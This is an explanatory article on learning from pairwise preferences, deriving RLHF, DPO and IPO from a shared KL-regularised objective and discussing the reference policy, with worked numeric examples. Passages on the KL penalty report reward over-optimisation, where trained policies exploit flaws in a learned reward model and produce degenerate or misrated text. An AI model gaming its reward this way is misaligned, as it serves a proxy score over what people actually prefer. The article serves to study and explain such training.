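# Unified frameworks for learning from pairwise preferences, and the role of the reference policy

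## What are preference pairs, reward models and reference policies?

Learning from pairwise preferences is a way of fine-tuning a language model on human comparisons. People pick the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they picked. The technique became famous through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it today between two other kinds of training that follow pretraining: imitation of worked examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

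Some methods for learning from pairwise preferences first fit a separate model of human judgment, called a reward model, and then train against it, while others train on the comparisons directly. Most also discourage the model in training from moving too far from a frozen earlier model, called the reference policy. Theorists have shown that many of these methods start from the same objective.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

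A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. The model therefore defines, for every prompt x, a distribution over all possible responses y, written π(y|x). Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Because the probability of a response of several hundred tokens is very small, researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

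Pretraining sets the model's probabilities by next-token prediction on a vast body of text, which makes the model good at continuing documents. In Lambert's example, an untuned Llama model with 405 billion parameters is given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then goes off topic to the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law.

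Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects much of this. Developers collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and raise the log-probability of each response. But Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that SFT reinforces every token of every demonstration equally. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already criticized such objectives in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* for not distinguishing an invented fact from a poorly chosen synonym. Comparisons provide the missing information about which of two responses is worse.

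### From comparisons to a reward

In the simplest case, a labeler reads a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l form a preference pair. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sped up data collection by having labelers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

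Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 instead of comparisons, but gave them up because good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model's output changed. Comparisons are noisy too. The labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a single pair is best treated as one draw from a random process. The quantity of interest is the preference probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'.

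The usual way to get from such choices to a numerical scale is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each response a number r(x, y), its reward, and assumes that

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the higher-reward response is preferred. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

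A reward model is a network that computes r. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula optimistically assumes that a person's chance of making a mistake approaches zero as the gap in r between the two options grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead includes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however large the gap.

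### KL divergence

The standard measure of how far one policy has moved from another is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference π_ref,

KL(π, π_ref) = the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses y sampled from π.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Identical policies have a divergence of zero.

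The order of the arguments matters, since averaging over the reference's responses instead of the policy's gives 0.51. If the policy dropped B, KL(π, π_ref) would rise only to 0.69, while the reversed quantity would become infinite. KL(π, π_ref) becomes infinite if π puts any probability on a response the reference never produces. A penalty on KL(π, π_ref) is therefore small when the policy abandons some of what the reference can write, and very large when it adopts something the reference would almost never write.

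### The two stages of RLHF, and the penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts in two stages. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons, then train the policy to produce responses that score highly on it. Unlike the earliest version, the modern version subtracts a penalty from the score as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. A network learned a reward from their choices while the agent trained to maximise it, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. These agents start out behaving randomly, so there was no reason to keep them close to their initial policy.

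A pretrained language model is a different starting point, since it already writes fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues began with GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year, in a version with 774 million parameters, and asked people to choose the best of four continuations. They then trained the policy on a modified reward:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. The regularisation coefficient β, which some papers write as τ, sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference's responses, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles. With these settings, a summary that is a hundred times as likely under the policy as under the reference has 0.46 subtracted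 from its reward, a little under half a standard deviation.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy helps keep the text grammatical. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's score for how positive a text sounded. Without the penalty, the policy responded to a passage of romantic fiction with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier did not score grammar, and nothing else in the objective favoured grammatical text. Fluent text can still be bad, as a coding error showed. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy pursued the worst-rated continuations while staying close to natural language. The resulting model wrote well-formed, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

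The other reason for a penalty is over-optimisation. A reward model is a proxy trained on a limited number of comparisons, and a policy optimised heavily for its scores will produce responses that the model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asking people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation people liked them less, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Summaries from one over-optimised policy still convey the gist of the post but open with phrases like "employee stubbornly postponees replacement".

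Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to general instructions to produce InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning with a per-token penalty for diverging from the SFT model. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

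The KL penalty is universally used, but how much it contributes is less clear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that the true reward was always known. Gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy increased. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward model's score but did not measurably raise gold reward, so at least in this setting, the penalty acted as a form of early stopping.

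How far a policy should move from its reference depends on the number of comparisons available. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained much smaller reward models on them. The attainable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, further divergence adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 22%, if K grows to match. The bound comes from a stylised model with independent, normally distributed rewards, but it fitted the experiments closely.

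### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

Three separate distributions are now in play:

- the policy π, which training changes;
- the reference policy π_ref, which stays fixed and from which the penalty measures distance;
- the data distribution μ, from which the compared responses came.

Papers do not always distinguish the policy that generates the pairs, μ, from the reference policy, π_ref. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol, but at one point it calls μ "the reference policy" and a page later uses the same name for π_ref. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) separates them more clearly in its formulas, where the reward is fitted to pairs sampled from μ and the penalty pulls the policy towards π_ref, with no requirement that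 μ and π_ref be equal.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that, in practice, developers use the SFT model as π_ref and start π from it. The source of the pairs varies much more, as the early experiments show.

| Experiment | Reference policy π_ref | Source of the compared responses (μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, offline | the initial language model | the reference policy |
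| Ziegler and colleagues, online | the initial language model | the reference policy at first, then increasingly the policy in training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | a model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | the current and initial policies, human-written summaries, various baselines |
| Ouyang and colleagues | the SFT model | mostly supervised policies, some policies already trained with reinforcement learning |

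Among these experiments, π, π_ref and μ coincide only in the offline and online runs of Ziegler and colleagues, and only before the first policy update. They never coincide in the experiment of Stiennon and colleagues, because people wrote some of the summaries that the labelers compared. A penalty towards π_ref keeps the policy near responses that are likely under π_ref, but the reward model is reliable near responses similar to those drawn from μ. If π_ref and μ differ greatly, a policy can stay close to π_ref and still produce text unlike any that the labelers compared.

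### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs collected before training starts. In online training, the current policy keeps generating new responses, which are judged and added to the training data, so μ changes with π.

RLHF on a fixed set of pairs uses both offline and online data. The human comparisons are offline, but in the second stage the policy continually generates new responses, which the reward model scores. A direct preference loss such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model, and in its basic form needs no new responses. Much of the difference between the two approaches depends on how well the pairs cover the responses that the trained policy produces.

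New comparisons help most when the policy starts to behave in ways that earlier comparisons didn't cover. Christiano and colleagues found that feedback gathered during training kept the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the task. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 offline comparisons did as well as 5,000 online ones. For summaries, with 60,000 comparisons each, labelers preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). These figures rest on few training runs, and the online system was difficult to operate because a fault in any part stopped the whole system and poor labelers were hard to catch before their answers had been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches, collecting comparisons,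 training on them, and then collecting new comparisons on the improved policy. Stiennon and colleagues did this a year later.

Every method built on these parts must use pairs from μ to train a policy π while keeping it close to π_ref. The remaining questions are what the methods have in common despite their different losses, and how the choice of reference policy affects the trained model.

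## How does one objective lead to both RLHF and DPO?

The second stage of RLHF searches for the policy that maximises

J(π) = (the average of r(y) over responses y sampled from π) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

Each prompt is a separate problem, so the notation here omits x. The policy that maximises the objective J has an exact formula. RLHF first fits a reward r to the comparisons, then approaches that policy by trial and error. DPO solves the same formula for the reward, so it can fit the policy to the comparisons in one step.

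### The optimal policy

The policy that maximises J is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the normalising constant Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z makes the results add up to 1.

The proof is short. Both parts of J are averages over responses sampled from π, so they combine into one:

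J(π) = average of { r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] }

= −β · average of log { π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] }.

The last square bracket equals Z · π_opt(y). Taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π_opt).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J therefore reaches its maximum, β log Z, when π = π_opt, and every other policy falls short by β · KL(π, π_opt). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, credits the formula to earlier work in reinforcement learning, such as Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on robot control.

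Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under the reference policy. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so the worst response is the most likely under the reference policy. At β = 1, the exponential factors are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.739, 0.815 and 0.600, which sum to Z ≈ 2.154. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28.

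| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, a policy that always answers A scores −0.30, because it earns the full reward of 2 but has a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 from the reference. The reference scores 0.50, and the optimum scores 0.77. As β shrinks, B's probability first rises, because probability shifts from C to B while the penalty is strong, and then falls, because it shifts from B to A once the penalty is weak.

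As β grows, the optimum approaches the reference, and as β approaches zero, its probability concentrates on A. Whatever the reward, the optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but the probability of a whole response can still be "astronomically small", as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. How much of the reference's behaviour survives training therefore depends on the optimum itself as well as on imperfections in training.

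Nobody can compute Z for real prompts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. RLHF systems instead approach the optimum through reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small updates that raise the probability of responses with a high score after the penalty. Since J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π_opt), every increase in J brings the policy closer to π_opt, even though Z is unknown.

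### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms in the formula for π_opt and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The unknown Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z cancels:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β { log [π_opt(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log [π_opt(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] }.

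The expression in curly brackets is the margin over the reference, h, so the reward difference at the optimum is βh. The margin equals δ − δ_ref, where δ = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) is the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses and δ_ref is the reference's gap. A positive h means the policy has shifted towards the preferred response relative to the reference.

The three-response example confirms this. At β = 1 the optimum gives A a probability of 0.3430 and C a probability of 0.2785, so δ = log (0.3430/0.2785) ≈ 0.21. For the reference policy, δ_ref = log (0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79. The margin h = δ − δ_ref is therefore 2.00, which is the difference between the rewards of A and C. At β = 0.5 the margin is 4.00, and multiplying by β gives 2 again.

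Under the Bradley-Terry model, then, a person prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(βh), where h is the margin of the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in the place of the optimal one, and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −(average of log σ(βh) over the preference pairs).

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy's implicit reward, β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], in place of r(y). The method needs no second stage because the trained policy already maximises J for its implicit reward. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference.

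Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form are as general as those of a separate reward model, as long as β is positive and π_ref gives every response some probability. Rewards for a prompt that differ only by a constant are interchangeable, because they have the same optimal policy and the same predicted preferences. Each group of interchangeable rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]. In the example at β = 1, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77, which are the original rewards minus β log Z ≈ 0.77.

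Z also cancels for rankings of more than two responses. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings, the probability of a ranking depends only on reward differences, so a similar loss follows.

### What a DPO update does

The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights is

∇L_DPO = −(average of β · σ(−βh) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)]).

Training moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes log π(y_w) up and log π(y_l) down. The reference's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the square bracket. They still affect how strong the push is through the weight σ(−βh).

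This weight is the probability, under the current implicit reward, of the choice the labeler did not make. When training starts from the reference policy, h is initially 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair with βh = 2 has a weight of 0.12, while a pair with βh = −2 has a weight of 0.88. Training concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. Without the weight, the push from each pair stays equally strong however far the policy has moved, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate.

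Because the weight depends on h and not on δ, it reflects how far the policy has moved from the reference toward the chosen response, not whether the policy ranks the two responses correctly. In the example, the reference gives C six times the probability of A, but a pair in which the labeler chose A over C starts with a weight of 0.5, like any other pair. When the policy gives A and C equal probability, h is log 6 ≈ 1.79, and at β = 1 the weight has already fallen to 1/7.

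Disagreement among labelers stops the push altogether. With rewards of 2 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose A over C 88% of the time and C over A 12% of the time. At β = 1 and h = 2, each pair that A won has a weight of 0.12, and each pair that C won has a weight of 0.88. The push in each direction is then 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, so the two cancel. If everyone chose A, there would be no opposing push, and h would grow without limit.

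The coefficient β sets this balance. The same 88% preference requires h = 2/β, which is 1 at β = 2 and 20 at β = 0.1. A margin of 20 means that training multiplies the odds of A against C by e^20, or about 485 million. For responses of 200 tokens, this margin averages only 0.1 per token on the logarithmic scale.

### What "equivalent" means

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by assuming that the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes people's choices. Azar and colleagues show in their Proposition 4 that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even if this assumption is false, provided that the loss for fitting the reward model has a finite minimiser.

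The proof is a change of variables. If π_r is the optimal policy for any reward function r, then r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βh for that policy, so the reward-model loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r. Conversely, any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref is optimal for its own implicit reward. So if r has the lowest possible reward-model loss, π_r must have the lowest possible DPO loss, because the implicit reward of any policy with a lower DPO loss would have a lower reward-model loss than r. The same reasoning works in the other direction, and the proof does not depend on how people actually choose.

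RLHF and DPO can produce the same policy without capturing what people prefer. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time, and the data contain each pair equally often. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so the second stage of RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO also returns the reference policy, with h = 0 for every pair.

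Equivalence here means that, with the same pairs, the same π_ref and the same β, perfect training by either method produces the same policy. That policy isn't necessarily good, because it can still rank a rejected response above the preferred one. At β = 2 in the example, it still gives C more than twice the probability of A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to rank preferred responses above rejected ones, but the two methods share an optimum whether or not it meets that condition.

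Both routes must also use the same loss. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that the change of variables works for other functions of the reward difference as well as for DPO's logistic loss. For each function, the direct loss on the policy has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model fitted by that function. The choice of function can still change which policy is optimal.

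### The conditions behind the equivalence

The reward-model loss can easily lack the required finite minimiser. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward rises. With only one or two labels per pair, this often happens even when people would disagree about the responses. This is one reason to ask whether the objective can be written in terms of preferences alone, without converting them to rewards.

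A second requirement is that the pairs cover the responses the policy might produce. The objective J contains π_ref but not the data distribution μ, which enters only through the fitted loss. If the pairs in the example compare A with B and never include C, the DPO loss at β = 1 fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, at 0.91. The policies (0.34, 0.38, 0.28) and (0.0475, 0.0525, 0.9) have the same loss. Azar and colleagues give a similar three-response example for a related loss, in which infinitely many policies are optimal.

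RLHF has the same gap in its data, since the comparisons provide no information about C's reward. But the reward network still outputs a number for C, and the second stage uses that number whenever the policy generates C. DPO has no such step, so C's probability changes only as a side effect of training on A and B. The two methods still have the same set of optimal policies, but they can reach different policies in that set. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough to determine all three probabilities, so full coverage does not require every possible pair. Even this coverage is far from achievable for real language models, so the result depends heavily on how training affects responses the data do not cover.

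The proof also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses and that the reward model can be any function. A real network has a limited number of weights, and a change that makes one response more likely also affects many others. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO then selects the best-fitting reward among those that its policies can express, and the fit depends on how often each pair was sampled. For exact optimisation without a reference policy, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that the two routes still agree if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards, even if that set does not include every possible reward.

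When they do not match, either RLHF or DPO can come out ahead under exact optimisation, depending on which network is too limited (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*). The paper also constructs a case with limited data in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to recover a useful reward. These results narrow the question of equivalence to when reward-based training and direct losses give different policies.

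The equivalence between RLHF and DPO applies only to the policy that perfect training would reach. Tang and colleagues caution that such arguments rely heavily on global minimisation, which may not happen in practice. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, so a policy's distance from the reference depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as on β. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, policies trained with a larger β tended to stay closer to the starting model, but the distance also changed during training.

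An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows that the shortfall can be substantial. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier both as the true reward and to label the preference pairs. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, they measured reward and divergence from the reference every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. At a given divergence, no policy can achieve a higher true reward than one that exactly maximises J for that reward. PPO must therefore have fallen short of its own optimum by at least the difference between its reward and DPO's at the same divergence.

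## Can the objective be written in preferences alone?

RLHF and DPO both turn people's choices into rewards, RLHF through a separate model and DPO through the policy's implicit reward. Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in RLHF. The first is that one number per response can replace pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted to recorded pairs stays accurate on the policy's new responses. DPO has no separate reward model, so it avoids the second approximation but keeps the first. To avoid both, they proposed a general objective, ΨPO, which replaces the reward with preference probabilities.

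### The ΨPO objective

Write p(y ≻ y') for the preference probability of y over y'. ΨPO looks for the policy that maximises

(the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over y sampled from π and y' sampled from μ) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

Ψ can be any function that never decreases, so a higher preference probability never lowers a response's score. The data distribution μ supplies the opponents. Each response therefore has a score

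g(y) = the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over y' sampled from μ,

and the objective is the RLHF objective J with g(y) in place of r(y). The formula for the optimal policy holds for any reward, so the optimum here is π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

ΨPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO when Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log [q/(1 − q)], and the Bradley-Terry model holds (Proposition 1 of the paper). Under that model, p(y ≻ y') is σ(r(y) − r(y')). The log-odds undo the sigmoid and leave r(y) − r(y'), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every y, so it does not affect the optimum. The equivalence between RLHF and DPO themselves does not require the Bradley-Terry model.

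The simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The score g(y) is then w(y), the win rate of y against the data distribution μ, and the first part of the objective is the chance that a response from the policy beats one from μ. Azar and colleagues call this case identity preference optimisation, or IPO.

In the previous section's example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If μ produces the three equally often, and a response ties with itself, their win rates are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. At β = 1, the IPO optimum is (0.13, 0.33, 0.54), much closer to the reference than the RLHF and DPO optimum of (0.34, 0.38, 0.28). At β = 0.2, IPO gives (0.35, 0.38, 0.27), almost the same as RLHF and DPO at β = 1. The same β therefore has a different effect in IPO than in RLHF and DPO, so comparing them at equal β is misleading.

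Win rates also depend on the opponents. If μ almost always produced C, A would win 88% of the time and B 73%, a difference of 0.15. If μ almost always produced A, the figures would be 50% and 27%, a difference of 0.23. Under the Bradley-Terry model, μ cancels out of the log-odds objective, but it remains in IPO's. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, μ and π_ref, so the effects of sampling and the reference policy can be studied separately.

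Working with probabilities also makes it possible to combine different kinds of preference. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) extend IPO to data in which people also compare responses by cost, such as harmfulness. Their policy maximises its win rate on quality, subject to a limit on how often people would judge its responses more costly. They also note that when the pairs come from the policy being trained, minimising the IPO loss amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium.

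### Why one-sided preferences defeat the penalty

The case for IPO rests on a weakness of the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, so an objective built on log-odds gives the two improvements equal weight.

If everyone prefers y to y', the log-odds and the fitted reward gap are both infinite. The gap stays infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy gives y' zero probability however large β is, and the KL penalty has no effect on this pair.

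People rarely agree completely, but small samples of their preferences often look unanimous. Azar and colleagues give an example in which 80% of people prefer one response to another. A single label is always unanimous, two labels agree 68% of the time, three labels 52% and five labels 33%. If two responses are compared only with each other and all the labels agree, the DPO optimum gives the loser zero probability, even if a fifth of people prefer it. Comparisons with other responses can prevent this, because the logistic loss has a finite minimum as long as a chain of recorded wins leads from every response to every other. Datasets with two responses per prompt and one label per pair never meet this condition.

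In a controlled test with known preferences, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that DPO and related losses converge to degenerate solutions.

RLHF fits its reward model to the same one-sided labels, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids this because the reward model underfits. Regularisation keeps the reward gap finite, so the second-stage penalty, weighted by β, can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference and the fitted gap is 3 instead of infinity, the second stage gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95 at β = 1 and 0.57 at β = 10.

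This explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues did not test it. A DPO policy whose implicit reward gap stops at 3 is the same policy that RLHF would reach with a fitted gap of 3, so RLHF is safer only if, in training, reward models stop short of the extreme solution more than DPO policies do. Developers can also stop DPO training early, as the paper acknowledges.

### From win rates to a loss on pairs

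IPO avoids the problem because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Two responses' win rates can differ by at most 1, so the optimal margin h between them is at most 1/β. Whatever people prefer, IPO's optimum changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the reference policy. That factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Developers could optimise this objective by reinforcement learning, with an estimated win rate as the reward. To avoid that expense, Azar and colleagues derived a direct preference loss. At the optimum, every pair of responses satisfies

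h(y, y') = [w(y) − w(y')] / β.

A natural loss is therefore the squared error in this equation:

L(π) = the average of {h(y, y') − [w(y) − w(y')]/β}² over y and y' sampled independently from μ.

The loss is zero at the IPO optimum. It is quadratic in the policy's log-probabilities, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and the optimum is unique if μ and π_ref give nonzero probability to the same responses.

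The loss uses the win rates w(y) and w(y'), but the dataset contains only individual labels I(y, y'), which are 1 if the person chose y and 0 if the person chose y'. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing w(y) − w(y') with I(y, y') changes the loss only by a constant. This is surprising because the average label for any particular pair is p(y ≻ y'), which generally differs from w(y) − w(y').

The replacement works because the discrepancies cancel across pairs. Let a(y) = log [π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h(y, y') = a(y) − a(y'). After expanding the two squares, the only terms that involve both the policy and the preferences are proportional to the average of h · I in one case and of h · [w(y) − w(y')] in the other. Since y and y' are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average win rate is 1/2, and both averages simplify to the average of a(y) · [2w(y) − 1].

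Each recorded comparison can serve twice, once with the winner first and I = 1, and once with the loser first, I = 0 and the sign of h reversed. The average of the two squared errors is

½ [(h − 1/β)² + h²] = [h − 1/(2β)]² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant, so the IPO loss is

L_IPO(π) = the average of [h − 1/(2β)]² over the preference pairs.

Azar and colleagues write τ for β, so their target is 1/(2τ). At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5. If a pair's labels all favor one response, DPO keeps increasing the margin h, although ever more weakly, while this squared loss reduces h once it exceeds the target.

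The published loss is also multiplied by β, a factor that the preprint (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) leaves out. The factor does not change the optimum, but it changes the size of the first training steps. Without it, the initial gradient with respect to h is proportional to 1/β, so a tenfold smaller β gives a tenfold larger gradient. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients, remove much of this difference.

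The simplest test case has two responses, equally likely under both μ and π_ref. If everyone prefers the first, its win rate is 3/4, since half of its opponents are copies of itself, and the second response's win rate is 1/4. The optimal margin is then 0.5/β, so IPO gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/β). The table compares this with DPO, and with the case where only 80% of people prefer the first response.

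| β | DPO, 80% prefer it | DPO, 100% prefer it | IPO, 80% prefer it | IPO, 100% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | >0.999 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If a response's true preference rate is 80% but a small sample shows 100%, the probability IPO gives that response at β = 1 rises from 0.57 to 0.62, while the probability DPO gives it rises from 0.80 to 1. IPO is less sensitive to the sampling error, but it also responds less to real differences in preference.

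### Limits of the target margin

IPO gives every recorded pair the same target, whether the better response is slightly better or far better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this uniform target amplifies the training signal on close pairs and suppresses it on easy ones. Repeated labels reduce the problem. If 80% of a pair's labels favour y, those labels pull the margin h towards 1/(2β), the other 20% pull it towards −1/(2β), and it settles at 0.3/β. With a single label per pair, this averaging happens only if the network treats similar pairs alike.

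The derivation also requires both responses to be sampled independently from the same distribution. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's response does not meet this condition. Training still fits the target margins as well as it can, but the resulting policy may not maximise the win rate against μ.

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) raise a different objection in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. IPO's loss, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can rise or fall together without increasing the loss. IPO therefore limits how far the policy's ratios move on the recorded pairs, which is weaker than limiting the KL divergence over all the responses the policy can generate.

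### The small experiments

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on problems small enough to check by hand, with only a few responses, no prompts and no neural network. The policy had one adjustable number per response. In the three-response experiments, they trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

In the first dataset, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. At every β, DPO converged to always choosing A, as expected, since nothing in the data limits A's lead. IPO aims for the same margin in all three pairs, which is impossible because the margin between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The best compromise is a margin of 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between A and C. With a uniform reference, this gives A a probability of 0.34 at β = 10, 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.1, and the experiment agreed with these values.

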